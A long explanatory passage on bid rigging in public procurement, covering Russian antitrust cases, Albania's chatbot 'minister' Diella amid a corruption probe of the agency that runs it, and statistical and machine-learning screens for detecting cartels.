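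Under another rule, a bidder whose applications fail three times in a quarter on the same platform can lose the deposit for the third. Courts applied the rule in a 2024 case summarised in goszakupki.tatarstan.ru's *The court saw the systematic violations of Law No. 44-FL* (2024). In an earlier case, described in goszakupki.tatarstan.ru's *The provision of the third application will be transferred* (2023), two courts sided with a company that had filed its first two faulty applications on the same day. Under this rule, a ram can therefore fail at least twice a quarter without losing a deposit, and a cartel with several spare firms can rotate them.

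In its 2020 announcement, the FAS also proposed starting every auction two hours after applications close, to prevent collusion. The short gap would give bidders less time to find one another and make a deal, but it would do little against firms that had agreed on a plan before applying.

### Firms that share an internet address

The Orenburg firms bid from a single IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Computers in the same office usually share one, so two supposed rivals with the same address may be working from the same office. Bid documents also contain metadata, such as the author's name and the creation time, which may match across two bids.

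BRACE Law Firm's *Antidumping Measures in Russian Public Procurement* (2025) describes a construction contract for a regional cancer centre in which two bidders submitted files with matching properties and identical PDF attachments. Investigators also had messages in which the buyer's officials and a company manager discussed a second bid from an affiliate. The buyer had set a 12-month deadline for work that normally took 23 months according to the design documents, which would probably have discouraged firms without inside knowledge. A court upheld the authority's decision against the buyer and the company.

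Bid arrival times can be another clue. Polishchuk (2023), in *Collusion in Public Procurement Auctions*, used timestamps from 4.4 million Russian sealed-bid auctions to look for firms that bid at almost the same moment. One person submitting both bids would produce this pattern, but so might two honest firms rushing to meet the same deadline.

Removing all these clues costs colluding bidders very little compared with the profit on a rigged contract. They can use a second internet connection to get a second address, submit the two bids on different days, and clean their files or create them separately. In Coventry, DSM had already thought of the metadata when it sent Squibb a PDF instead of a spreadsheet.

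A shared IP address becomes weaker evidence of collusion once colluding firms start using separate internet connections. Suppose 1,000 pairs of firms often bid in the same tenders, and 20 of the pairs collude. Sixteen of the colluding pairs share an IP address, as do 20 honest pairs that rent offices in the same building or use the same bidding consultant. Of the 36 pairs with a matching address, 16 are colluding. If 14 of those 16 get a second connection, only 2 of the remaining 22 matches are colluding pairs.

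Many firms don't bother to hide their connections, however. BRACE Law Firm's *Cartel Collusion in Russian Public Procurement* (2019) listed a shared IP address among the signs that the FAS commonly treats as evidence of a cartel. Yet the FAS found that two medicine suppliers used the same infrastructure to bid in 109 procurements between 2022 and 2024, according to Business Magazine's *FAS revealed a cartel in the supply of vital medicines* (2025). The contracts were worth more than 1.1 billion roubles. Cartels that hide their connections better are less likely to appear in such reports.

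Radionov (2024), in *Исключение антимонопольного иммунитета на подконтрольную группу лиц при заключении картеля на торгах*, explains that until September 2023, companies under common control in Russia could legally agree on their bids. Control meant holding more than half of the votes in another company or acting as its executive body. Some firms accused of collusion admitted the agreement and tried to use management contracts or cooperation agreements to prove that one of them controlled the other. Radionov, a deputy head of the FAS, argues that companies with a single interest have no honest reason to bid against each other, since taking part twice adds costs without adding profit. The amended law removed the exemption for tenders, so it also covers openly owned subsidiaries, which would not have needed to disguise themselves as shills did in Turin's average-bid auctions.

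### When a shared address is not enough

The FAS lost a St Petersburg case in three courts despite having nearly every clue of this kind. Two companies had bid in ten tenders held by the city's tram and trolleybus operator in 2022 and 2023, for work that included information systems and the decoration of vehicles. They used the same IP address and premises, shared some staff and contact details, and generally applied on the same dates. The price never fell by more than 1%.

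The courts accepted that a long financial relationship explained the shared offices and staff. They also said that no law requires a bidder to cut its price by any particular amount, and that the authority had not shown that the pair tried to keep other firms out. In June 2026 a judge of Russia's Supreme Court found that the authority's appeal deserved attention and sent it to a full hearing (Верховный Суд Российской Федерации, 2026).

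The appeal relies partly on how the companies behaved in other tenders. The authority says the two companies bid actively and brought the price down substantially when outsiders were bidding, but cut it by 1% at most when they were alone. In an open auction, two independent firms are enough to bring the price down to roughly the higher of their two costs, so if both can profitably bid 20% below the reserve price against an outsider, they can do so against each other.

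That comparison seems better evidence than the shared address, and the pattern is more expensive to hide, because the pair would have to cut prices when no outsider was bidding and so give up the profit that made collusion worthwhile. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the tenders may have involved different work. The authority also says that one of the companies sometimes bid outside its normal business. That company might have dropped out early because its costs were high, although it would then be odd for it to keep entering such tenders.

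Firms can also use software to limit how far their bids lower the price. BRACE Law Firm reports that in February 2018 two regional FAS offices opened cases over bidding robots, programs that place bids automatically. The firms had set the robots to bid no lower than 0.5% to 1% below the reserve price. Russian law now treats using software that makes such decisions without human involvement as an aggravating factor in setting the fine.

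### Officials who supply the inputs

Identity checks help buyers that want to find collusion, but some buyers take part in it. The FAS opened 82 cases of suspected collusion between bidders and buyers in 2018, up from 48 the year before. Each tender on the platform has to state what the buyer wants and how much it will pay, and a favoured firm can help set both.

BRACE Law Firm's 2025 review describes a health ministry's purchase of disinfectants for its hospitals. A representative of the eventual winner attended the ministry's meetings and helped write specifications containing "blocking positions", presumably items that rivals could not supply. The company also told the ministry which firms to ask for price estimates. In another case, a hospital buying medical gloves received price quotes from firms affiliated with a bidder. A platform could have run both auctions as designed without any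 bidder breaking a rule the platform could check. Drawing a secret reserve price at random would not help much if officials had chosen the range from inflated quotes.

Quality marks are another input that bidders can buy. Asia Business Daily's *‘Bomb Score’ in Competing Consortium... 50 Million KRW Bribe from Audit Firm* reports that South Korean prosecutors charged an official and two professors with taking bribes from firms that supervise building work, in connection with tenders held by the state housing corporation and the Public Procurement Service. People gave the marks in this case, but a formula that combined price and quality would have counted a corrupt mark the same way as an honest one.

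### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a virtual minister called Diella and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Diella had begun that January as a chatbot that guided people through the government's online services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed the chatbot and runs those services, along with much of the state's other computing.

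Diella does not appear to have chosen a supplier. Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Diella was still a chatbot in February 2026, and that an Albanian IT expert said there was no public evidence it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Rama has said that it will eventually help to monitor purchases and evaluate tenders. By August 2026 the government had not fully explained how this would work, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

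By then prosecutors were investigating AKSHI itself. In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court placed its director and deputy director under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some of them cash in wine boxes, and authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials but not indicted them, and the investigation was still open a month later, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

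Tirana Times' *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings, BIRN* (2025) describes an alleged scheme in which the agency set its reserve price by averaging several companies' estimates of what the work might cost, and the same companies then bid. If four firms expect a job to cost €100,000 and all quote €180,000, the reserve price is €180,000. If one of them instead quotes €100,000, the reserve price falls only to €160,000. A contractor at the centre of the case made almost €11 million in profit on revenue of nearly €18 million in 2024.

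Prosecutors say the agency also demanded security clearances for work that involved no classified information, which kept most competitors out. It disqualified some firms that had offered lower prices. One businessman without the clearances kept bidding and appealing. Prosecutors say that in August 2025 men posing as investigators kidnapped him and threatened him until he agreed to withdraw his appeals.

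Even if Diella had evaluated these tenders without a mistake, it would have compared the bids with an inflated reserve price, rejected the firms that lacked the clearance, and picked the best of the remaining bids. The group would not have needed to deceive it, for example with hidden instructions in the bid documents. Officials are also alleged to have judged inconsistently whether bidders met the criteria, and an AI system that applied the same standard to everyone would make that part of the scheme harder.

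To deal with the rest, the system would need price estimates from a source other than the bidders, such as records of what other buyers had paid. It would also need the power to question whether a contract required a security clearance. The government has not said that Diella will have either. AKSHI manages both Diella and the state's databases, so its officials could influence what information the system received.

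## Statistical traces of collusion in bids

Colluding firms can hide a shared internet address, but they still have to submit prices. For more than thirty years economists have looked for patterns in those prices that arise from collusion but not from competition. Their screens take something a competing bidder would do, such as charging more for a job that is further away, and search old tenders for firms that don't do it. Honest firms sometimes don't do it either, and the screens that rule out more of the innocent explanations usually need more data or miss more cartels.

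### Bids that ignore costs

A firm that wants a contract estimates what the work will cost and adds a margin, so it tends to bid higher when the site is far away or it already has plenty of work. A firm submitting a cover bid only has to bid above the designated winner, so its own costs barely affect its bid.

Porter and Zona (1993), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, looked for differences between competitive and cartel bids in tenders for road paving. Several cartel members bid for most of the jobs, but only one bid seriously. Porter and Zona estimated how cost measures, such as distance and backlog of work, affected which firm bid lowest, and separately how these measures affected the ranking of all the bids. If everyone is competing, the two estimates should agree, because the costs that decide who comes first also decide who comes second and third. The ranking followed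 costs among firms outside the cartel, but not among the cartel's losing bids.

Suppose three firms are 5, 20 and 40 miles from a site, and each mile adds £1,000 to a firm's costs. If they compete, the nearest firm will usually bid lowest and the most distant highest. If the nearest firm is the designated winner and the other two pick cover prices at random, the 40-mile firm will underbid the 20-mile firm half the time. Bids in an honest market could show a similar pattern if the analyst has left out something important, such as a quarry that supplies the most distant firm with cheap gravel.

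In Ohio, collusion left a geographical pattern in bids for school milk contracts. Dairies around Cincinnati rigged these contracts for most of the 1980s, and executives of two dairies confessed in 1993, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *Case Study* (2015). The firms had agreed to let each dairy keep the school districts it already supplied. Porter and Zona's *Ohio School Milk Markets* (1999) compared the Cincinnati dairies with a control group. Milk is expensive to transport, yet the Cincinnati dairies bid more aggressively in distant districts, where they faced outsiders, than near home, where they faced one another. Porter and Zona estimate that collusion raised prices by about 6.5% on average, which is roughly the cost of shipping the milk 50 miles and well below the CMA's working figure of 20%.

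Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, turned the link between bids and costs into two general conditions. A simple version of their model is

*b* = *α* + *β* × (own distance) + *γ* × (rival's distance) + *e*

where *b* is a firm's bid, the Greek letters are constants that the analyst estimates, and *e* is the part of the bid that measured costs leave unexplained.

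Conditional independence means that one firm's *e* should not help to predict another's. If costs predict bids of £105,000 from firm A and £115,000 from firm B, and the firms bid £112,000 and £122,000, both bids are £7,000 higher than predicted. That could easily happen once, but if A and B are repeatedly high or low at the same time, they may be setting their prices together. Alternatively, they may both know something that the analyst doesn't, for instance that the site floods every spring.

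Exchangeability means a firm should respond to a rival's costs, not its name, so *γ* should be the same for every rival. If A cuts its bid by £6,000 when firm C has a depot beside the site, it should cut its bid by the same amount when B has a depot there, provided B's costs are the same as C's. If it cuts its bid by only £1,000, A doesn't seem to regard B as a competitor. The innocent explanation is that B is less efficient than C in some way that distance doesn't capture.

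Bajari and Ye applied both tests to 495 contracts for sealing road surfaces in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. The vast majority of firms passed, but two pairs failed at least one test. Both pairs included the largest firm in the market, whose owner had received a prison sentence for bid rigging in the 1980s. Bajari and Ye then asked two experienced owners of road-sealing businesses what profit margins were normal. Collusion by either pair would have implied much higher margins than these two owners thought plausible, and after taking their opinions into account, Bajari and Ye found that competition was almost certain. This conclusion depends heavily on the opinions of two people who made their living in the market being studied.

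Cost-based tests also require every bid, the location and workload of every bidder, and an independent measure of each job's size. Bajari and Ye bought a commercial database, telephoned hundreds of local governments to fill the gaps in it, and wrote a program to look up distances. Even so, they had an engineer's cost estimate for fewer than a third of the projects. Costs must also vary from one tender to the next, because otherwise any set of bids consistent with competition is equally consistent with a cartel of some of the firms.

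### Bids that are too alike

Buyers rarely have data on firms' costs, so many use screens that need only the bids. The best known is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the bids in a tender (a measure of their spread) divided by their average. Cover bidders often work from a figure that the designated winner has given them, so their bids tend to bunch together and the coefficient is low. Cover bidders also like to leave a safety margin so that they don't win by mistake. A second screen therefore measures the gap between the two lowest bids relative to the spread of the losing bids:

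gap ratio = (*b*₂ − *b*₁) ÷ *s*

where *b*₁ is the lowest bid, *b*₂ is the next lowest, and *s* is the standard deviation of all the bids except *b*₁. The first two tenders below are invented, and the others use the bids from Coventry in millions of pounds.

| Tender | Bids | Coefficient of variation | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 92, 96, 100, 104, 113 | 8.0% | 0.55 |
| Rigged | 100, 105, 106, 107, 107 | 2.8% | 5.2 |
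| Coventry, all bidders | 3.73, 3.88, 4.02, 4.19, 4.83 | 10.4% | 0.37 |
| Coventry, colluding firms only | 3.73, 4.02, 4.83 | 13.6% | 0.51 |

On both measures, Coventry resembles the competitive tender, even if the analyst already knows which three firms were colluding. Scudder's bid was 30% above DSM's, which spread the bids out. An authority would normally average these figures over many tenders, so one miss doesn't show that the screens are useless. But they work only against cartels whose cover bids are close together, and cover bids don't need to be.

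These screens can flag honest firms too. Firms that buy the same materials from the same suppliers will submit similar bids, and a firm with a real cost advantage may win by a wide margin. Oderbolz, Rutz and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Bid Rigging*, note that a pattern that looks suspicious in one market may be normal in another, so whoever sets the thresholds has to know the market. They work for a consultancy that built a screening tool for a Swiss canton, which has used it for several years.

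Switzerland's competition authority was among the first to use bidding statistics. In *Screening for Bid Rigging – Does It Work?*, Imhof, Karagök and Rutz (2018) document both low spreads and wide gaps in rigged Swiss tenders. They also describe an investigation that began with statistical screens and ended in a successful prosecution, as Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2022) note in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*. Two simple statistics can therefore be enough to start a successful investigation, though one case can't establish how many other cartels they would miss. Researchers have since combined them with other statistics in trained classifiers.

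### Missing bids

In Japan a version of the gap turned up across whole sets of tenders. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, studied about 7,100 municipal tenders held between 2004 and 2018 and 78,000 national ones held between 2001 and 2006. For every bid they calculated

Δ = (own bid − lowest rival bid) ÷ reserve price

which is negative for the winner and positive for everyone else. The losers were not far behind. In the municipal tenders, half of the losing bids were above the winner's by no more than 2% of the reserve price. Yet very few were right next to it.

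To see why this is odd, suppose a firm bids £100,000 for each of 100 contracts that would each cost it £90,000 to carry out. It wins 20 of them, and no rival bids less than £103,000 for any of those 20. If it had bid £102,000 every time, it would have won the same 20 contracts and made £240,000 instead of £200,000. Such a gap proves nothing in a single tender, because the firm bid without seeing the other bids. Over many tenders with published results, though, a competing firm would notice that no rival was close behind and would raise its bids. A designated winner bids the price it agreed with the other members of the cartel, even if a different price would earn it more.

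The test that Chassang and colleagues built on this needs no information about costs. Let *W*(0) be the share of tenders that a firm wins with its actual bids, and *W*(*ρ*) the share it would have won if every bid had been higher by a proportion *ρ*. Competition requires

*W*(0) ≥ (1 + *ρ*)*W*(*ρ*)

In the example, *W*(0) is 0.20, while 1.02 × *W*(0.02) is 0.204, so the firm fails. (With only 100 tenders the difference could be chance, so a real test needs more data.)

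The inequality favours bidders because it assumes their costs are zero, the lowest possible. The analyst doesn't know the actual costs, and a firm with lower costs gives up more profit with each lost contract. With costs of £90,000, a 2% price rise increases profit unless the firm loses at least one in six of its wins, but with zero costs, losing about one in fifty is enough to justify not raising the price.

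No competitive market can explain the extreme form of the pattern, in which close losing bids are almost absent, whatever the firms' costs, however much or little they know about one another, and however conditions change between tenders. A competing firm won't pass up a price rise that it expects to be profitable, and because results are published after each tender, its expectations should be right on average. The argument does assume that winning one contract doesn't change the cost of later ones. Chassang and colleagues think the obvious exceptions are unlikely to explain their data. A firm short of capacity, for example, has even more reason to raise its bids.

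Most of the Japanese data do not show the extreme form. The gap is easy to see on a chart of all the tenders, but when Chassang and colleagues applied the inequality to the full datasets, they could rule out competition for only a very small share of bids. They suggest that mixing honest tenders with rigged ones hides the effect. The test is more powerful when the analyst also considers whether firms could have gained by bidding less.

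The two calculations can be combined for the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion. Before October 2009, a bidder there won 22.6% of the time on average. By bidding 2% less, it would have won 66.2% of the time. A competing firm would pass this up only if it made less than about 3% on its bids, since otherwise the extra contracts would more than make up for the lower price. But a firm with such a thin margin loses little when it loses a contract, so raising its price by 0.08% would be profitable unless it lost about one win in forty as a result. In Tsuchiura it would have lost almost none. The firms' costs would therefore have to be high to explain why they didn't cut their bids, and low to explain why they didn't raise them. If every firm bid at least 2.5% above its costs, at most 40% of the bids can have been competitive.

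The missing bids also appear where one would expect collusion. The gap is pronounced among bids above 90% of the reserve price and much weaker among those below 80%. The Japan Fair Trade Commission investigated four groups of firms in the national data, and in three of them the gap disappeared after the investigation began. The fourth group, suppliers of prestressed concrete, at first denied the charges and seems to have kept colluding for some time.

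This evidence also counts against some innocent explanations. If the gap came from firms rounding their bids, it should be just as clear at low prices and after the investigations. Careless bidding doesn't explain it well either, since random mistakes would put some bids in the gap. Chassang and colleagues also considered whether winners bid low because they expected to renegotiate later. The Japanese contracts scale payment for extra work to the original bid, so a firm that expected extra work would still have gained by bidding higher.

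### Near ties

Many cartels leave no such gap, perhaps because their cover bidders are less cautious. Close bids can also reveal a cartel. In Japanese national tenders with a secret reserve price, firms bid again if every first bid exceeds the reserve. Chassang and Kawai (2025), in *Collusion in Public Procurement*, report that the lowest bidder in the first round was also lowest in the second more than 95% of the time. This was true even when the two lowest first bids were almost equal, although the second-lowest bidder should then have overtaken the lowest about half the time. The second- and third-lowest bidders did swap places about half the time. The obvious explanation is that the cartel had chosen the winner in advance and didn't care about the order of the losers.

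Kawai and colleagues developed a version that works without a second round. Let *P*(*b*) be a firm's chance of winning with a bid of *b*, and call a tender a near tie if the firm and its closest rival are within a small amount *ε* of each other. Then

chance of winning a near tie = [*P*(*b*) − *P*(*b* + *ε*)] ÷ [*P*(*b* − *ε*) − *P*(*b* + *ε*)] ≈ ½

The numerator is the chance that the closest rival bids just above the firm, which then narrowly wins. The denominator is the chance that the rival bids just above or just below it. Suppose a firm bids £100,000 and has a 30% chance of winning. At £99,500 its chance would be 32%, and at £100,500 it would be 28%. At £100,000, it is therefore in a near tie 4% of the time and wins half of those tenders.

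A competing firm should expect to win at least about half of its near ties. If it lost most of them, it would cut its price very slightly to win many more contracts. Firms on average can't win more than half, because every near tie has one winner and at least one loser. The winner of a near tie is therefore effectively random, so any characteristic of the firms should be equally common among narrow winners and narrow losers.

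Two of the warning signs that authorities list most often can also appear without collusion. Firms may take turns winning because they are rotating bids, or because firms that have just won are too busy to bid low. A supplier may keep a contract for years because a cartel protects it, or because it knows the job. The test avoids this problem because such cost differences explain why some firms win more often, but not why they should win auctions decided by very small margins. Unlike the missing-bids test, it also allows winning one contract to change the cost of the next.

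Kawai and colleagues applied this method to the Ohio milk contracts. Overall, existing suppliers won about 86% of the time in the rigged districts and 81% in the control group, a difference too small to be much use. The difference was large in near ties, where narrow winners in the rigged districts were 38 percentage points more likely than narrow losers to be the existing supplier. In the control group the gap was 7 points, which could be chance. The 38-point estimate is imprecise because it comes from fewer than 200 auctions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 73 points.

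In some 11,000 Japanese municipal tenders, narrow winners had less recent work than narrow losers, which suggests bid rotation. The difference came from the higher-priced half of the tenders, as one would expect if a cartel caused it. Existing suppliers, however, were about as over-represented among narrow winners at low prices as at high ones, although the low-price sample was small. Kawai, Nakabayashi and a third economist also ran the test on data from five other jurisdictions, and in *A Study of Bid-Rigging in Procurement Auctions* they estimate that at least 3% of Indonesian auctions were not competitive.

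The same logic applies to scoring auctions, except that the near ties are in score instead of price. Japan's transport ministry awards most of its construction contracts to the bid with the highest ratio of quality to price. If the firms compete, narrow winners and narrow losers should bid the same price on average. Under a cartel, their prices will often differ when the designated winner is not the best firm. Suppose the winner has a quality mark of 120 and bids 100, for a score of 1.20. A rival with a mark of 130 has to bid more than 108.3 to lose, so it bids 109 and narrowly loses with a score of 1.19, at a price 9% higher than the winner's.

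Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, illustrate the test with Nippo Corporation, a large paving company that the Japanese authority caught in a bid-rigging scheme. They estimated how far a losing bid's price was above the winner's in the ministry tenders Nippo entered, when the two bids had almost equal scores. Before the investigation, the gap was 3.7% of the winner's price. Afterwards it was 0.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

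The contrast is sharp, though the earlier estimate rests on only 73 observations. Nippo is also a less certain example of a known cartel than the Ohio dairies, because the authority had prosecuted the firms over an expressway operator's contracts, not the ministry's. Press reports suggested that they had colluded on the ministry's contracts too.

Kawai and Nakabayashi then tested a little over 4,000 firms, using this test and a similar one for bids that nearly tied on price. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,143 firms failed at least one. If every firm were competing, about 5% would fail the first test by chance. About 15% did, so up to a third of the firms flagged by that test could be false positives. Kawai and Nakabayashi then looked at each firm's chart and kept only the 240 clearest cases. Some of these firms later received letters about their bidding as part of an experiment. Kawai and Nakabayashi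 estimate that fewer than 2% of the 240 failed by chance. The estimate doesn't cover firms that won too many near ties for a reason other than chance or collusion, such as an official telling them what their rivals had bid.

### What a flag proves

Firms that pass these screens may still be colluding. Bajari and Ye describe a cartel that includes every firm in the market. Each member works out the bid it would make under honest competition, then multiplies it by 1.1. This cartel satisfies both of their conditions. It would also pass the coefficient of variation, the gap ratio, the missing-bids inequality and the near-tie test, because multiplying every bid by the same number does not change the ranking or the relative gaps. Bajari and Ye knew of no real cartel that had done anything similar. Such a cartel would be hard to run, because any member could win more work by secretly multiplying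 by 1.09 instead.

A low coefficient of variation shows only that the bids are unusually similar, but bids that fail the missing-bids or near-tie test are hard to reconcile with firms that each try to maximize their own profit from the tender and have a realistic idea of what their rivals will do. Even then, the firms may not have colluded. Chassang and colleagues note that a firm competing honestly can fail their test if it persistently misjudges its rivals.

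Firms can also collude without communicating. Two dairies may stay out of each other's districts because both expect a price war if they don't. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it can raise prices as much as an explicit agreement. US law does not punish it, and Chassang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot distinguish it from explicit collusion. Some patterns do point towards communication. It is hard to see how firms could repeatedly lose sealed-bid tenders by very small margins, and almost never win by such margins, without knowing the winner's price in advance.

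Suspicious bids alone may not be enough to start a case. Chassang and Kawai note that since the US Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have needed more evidence to reach discovery, when they can demand the other side's documents. This is difficult because the proof of an agreement is usually in those documents.

Authorities can still use a flag to support an application for a search warrant. A company's compliance staff can use one to find out whether its sales managers are rigging bids without the board's knowledge. Public buyers have the most freedom, since they don't have to prove a conspiracy before inviting more bidders to the next tender or choosing an award rule that is harder to rig.

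## Screens trained on known cartels

Each of the statistics above measures one sign of collusion. An investigator still has to decide how low a coefficient of variation has to be to look suspicious, and how to weigh it against the gap between the two lowest bids. Since the late 2010s, researchers have increasingly left such decisions to machine learning. They take tenders from decided cartel cases, add tenders they believe were honest, and fit a model to separate the two groups. The model can then score tenders that nobody has investigated.

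### From a cartel decision to a score

In *Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels*, Huber and Imhof (2018) used 483 Swiss tenders for road construction and related work, which they first labelled as rigged or competitive. Four cartels had rigged 300 of them, and the other 183 came from the years after those cartels ended. The sample is unusually clean because every bidder in the first group was colluding and, according to Huber and Imhof, every bidder in the second was competing.

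They then calculated a set of screens for each tender. The coefficient of variation averaged 3.5% in the rigged tenders and 7.9% in the competitive ones. A variant of the gap ratio divides the gap between the two lowest bids by the average gap between losing bids. It averaged 2.2 in the rigged tenders and 1.0 in the competitive ones.

The next step is training. One of their simpler models uses only these two screens:

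*z* = 1.51 − 0.47 × (coefficient of variation, in %) + 0.95 × (gap measure)

probability of collusion = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

Training means choosing the three numbers in the first line so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A tender with the rigged group's average values gets a probability of 88%, and one with the competitive group's average values gets 22%. The Coventry tender would get about 5%, although three of its five bidders were colluding.

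Huber and Imhof's main models use more screens. One is a lasso, a regression that starts with many combinations of screens and drops those that add little. The other is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of decision trees and neural networks. Huber and Imhof trained each model on a random three-quarters of the tenders, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. The lasso classified 82% of the test tenders correctly and the ensemble 83%. Calling every tender rigged would have been right 62% of the time.

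Finally, the model needs a threshold, the predicted probability of collusion at which it flags a tender. At 50%, the ensemble flagged 88% of the rigged tenders but also 24% of the competitive ones. At 70%, which Huber and Imhof prefer, it flagged 80% of the rigged tenders and 14% of the competitive ones.

The held-out tenders came from the same four cartels as the training tenders. The test therefore measures how well a model finds more tenders from a cartel that an authority has already found, which is easier than finding a new cartel.

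### When some of the bidders are honest

Most cartels don't include every bidder, and outsiders' bids make collusion harder to detect. Suppose four colluding firms bid 100, 104, 105 and 106, and an honest firm with higher costs bids 120. The coefficient of variation is 2.5% for the four cartel bids, but including the honest bid raises it to 7.1%, close to the Swiss average for competitive tenders. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (Imhof, Viklund and Huber, 2025) reports that accuracy fell to between 61% and 77% when researchers applied methods like Huber and Imhof's to cartels with outsiders.

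One remedy is to calculate the screens for every possible subgroup of bidders. The tender above has five subgroups of four bids, and the one without the outsider has the low coefficient of variation that a cartel would produce. The model can then use the lowest value across subgroups as well as the average. In Swiss data, this improved accuracy by only four or five percentage points, probably in part because large honest tenders also contain similar bids by chance. A tender with ten bidders has 210 subgroups of four, and some will look like a cartel.

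Imhof and colleagues took a different approach, based on cartel members repeatedly bidding in the same tenders. They treat tenders as points in a network and link those with similar bidders. If firms A, B, C and D bid in one tender and A, B, C and E in another, the similarity is 3/5, because the tenders share three of the five firms. The model combines each tender's screens with those of its neighbours, giving more weight to neighbours with similar bidders and dates. A rigged tender with an unusual spread of bids can still get a high score because the same firms' other tenders look suspicious.

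To see whether the model could find new cartels, they trained it on all but one market and tested it on the one left out. Across four Swiss markets and four from Okinawa in Japan, it was right 91% of the time on average, compared with 76% for an ensemble without the network. Adding Brazil, Finland and Sweden lowered the averages to 84% and 74%. (The paper's abstract counts twelve markets here, but its results cover eleven.)

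The network clearly helps, but 91% is probably too optimistic for a truly new market. Imhof and colleagues tried dozens of settings and reported the one that did best on the held-out markets. The first 15 settings they tried averaged 85%. The held-out markets were also closely related to some of the training markets. When they held out an Okinawan market, the training data still contained three others from the same islands, with some of the same firms. Brazil, Finland and Sweden had no closely related markets in the training data, and there the model was right 69%, 73% and 71% of the time. In Brazil, calling every tender honest would have been right 68% of the time.

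Relying on neighbours can also produce false positives. In one Swiss market, a small group of firms colluded and then kept bidding against one another after the cartel ended. The model wrongly flagged 18 of the 38 later tenders, apparently because it linked them to the earlier rigged ones. The ensemble without the network scored 87% in this market, against 78% for the network model. An authority that used the network model to monitor former cartel members would risk flagging them for past collusion.

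### Seventy-three cartels in seven countries

The widest test so far covers 73 cartels in Bulgaria, France, Hungary, Latvia, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. In *Public procurement cartels*, Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues matched court and competition authority decisions to public records of contracts from 2004 to 2021. The decisions rarely identified enough individual contracts, so the researchers labelled every contract that a convicted firm won during the cartel period as rigged, whatever the product, and every contract it won afterwards as honest. This gave 6,548 contracts labelled rigged, about 70% of them Spanish, and 9,068 labelled honest.

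Most of the seven countries don't publish losing bids, so Fazekas and colleagues could not calculate the coefficient of variation or the gap ratio. They instead used available data such as the number of bids, the winning price relative to the buyer's estimate, the use of subcontractors, and the number of buyers a firm sold to. Their best model was a random forest, which trains many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their predictions by majority vote.

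When they trained and tested a model on a single cartel, as much earlier research had done, it was right 93% to 97% of the time. Models trained on many cartels did less well, and the result depended on which contracts they held out:

| Contracts held out for testing | Accuracy | Ranking score | Honest contracts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample from all cartels | 84% | 0.90 | 12% |
| All contracts of some cartels | 72% | 0.66 | 43% |
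| All contracts of one country | 69% | 0.58 | 20% |

The ranking score, usually called the AUC, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen rigged contract a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

The model can find further contracts of cartels in its training data, but it is much weaker at finding new cartels and close to guessing in countries left out of training. In those countries, its ranking score was 0.58 and its accuracy was 69%, while a rule that never flagged anything would have been right 63% of the time on average across the seven countries. Fazekas and colleagues take these results as a sign that the model has learned general patterns of collusion, which is hard to accept given the ranking score.

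One reason a model trained on one cartel can misjudge another is that cartels rig tenders in opposite ways. In some, members stay away so that the designated winner faces few bids. In others, they submit many cover bids. The random forest gives high scores to firms whose tenders attract very few bids or very many. A model trained on a single cartel learns only one of these patterns and can classify the other as honest bidding. It may also pick up differences between the collusive and competitive periods that have nothing to do with collusion, such as a change in the kind of work on offer.

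Even when collusion has the same effect everywhere, markets start from different levels. Imhof and colleagues found that rigging changed the bids in a similar way in 12 of the 13 markets they collected, but the average coefficient of variation differed greatly between them:

| Market | Rigged tenders | Honest tenders |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland B | 3.5% | 8.3% |
| Switzerland A | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Switzerland C | 7.4% | 10.8% |
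| Brazil | 6.8% | 17.3% |

Bids are spread slightly more widely in the average rigged tender in market C than in the average honest tender in market A, so no single cutoff works for both markets, even though both are in Switzerland.

In the thirteenth market, Ohio school milk, the network model flagged 22% of the tenders that Imhof and colleagues had labelled as rigged and 27% of the honest ones, so a flag was weak evidence that a tender was honest. Most of these tenders had only three bids, which leaves little pattern to measure. Economists had found traces of the cartel by looking at distance and near ties, but the model had been trained on construction cartels and relied on different patterns.

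### What a flag is worth

Accuracy figures also give a poor idea of how many flags will be correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged, and a screen correctly classifies 80% of the rigged tenders and 80% of the clean ones. It flags 40 rigged tenders and 190 clean ones, so only about 17% of its flags are correct. This problem is less visible in researchers' samples, which contain far more rigged tenders than a real market probably does. In Fazekas and colleagues' test on known cartels, 80% of flags were correct, but 40% of the contracts were rigged. If 5% of contracts were rigged and the error rates stayed the same, 24% of flags would be correct.

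Raising the threshold helps a little. The table applies the error rates of Huber and Imhof's ensemble to the same 1,000 tenders.

| Threshold | Rigged tenders flagged | Clean tenders flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44 | 228 | 16% |
| 70% | 40 | 133 | 23% |
| 80% | about 38 | about 95 | 28% |

Looking at several tenders together helps much more. Suppose an authority examines 1,000 groups of firms, 50 of which collude, and each group has met in ten tenders. The authority follows up only the groups with at least six flagged tenders. If the screen is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the authority will follow up 48 of the colluding groups and about 6 of the honest ones, so nearly nine in ten of those it follows up will be colluding.

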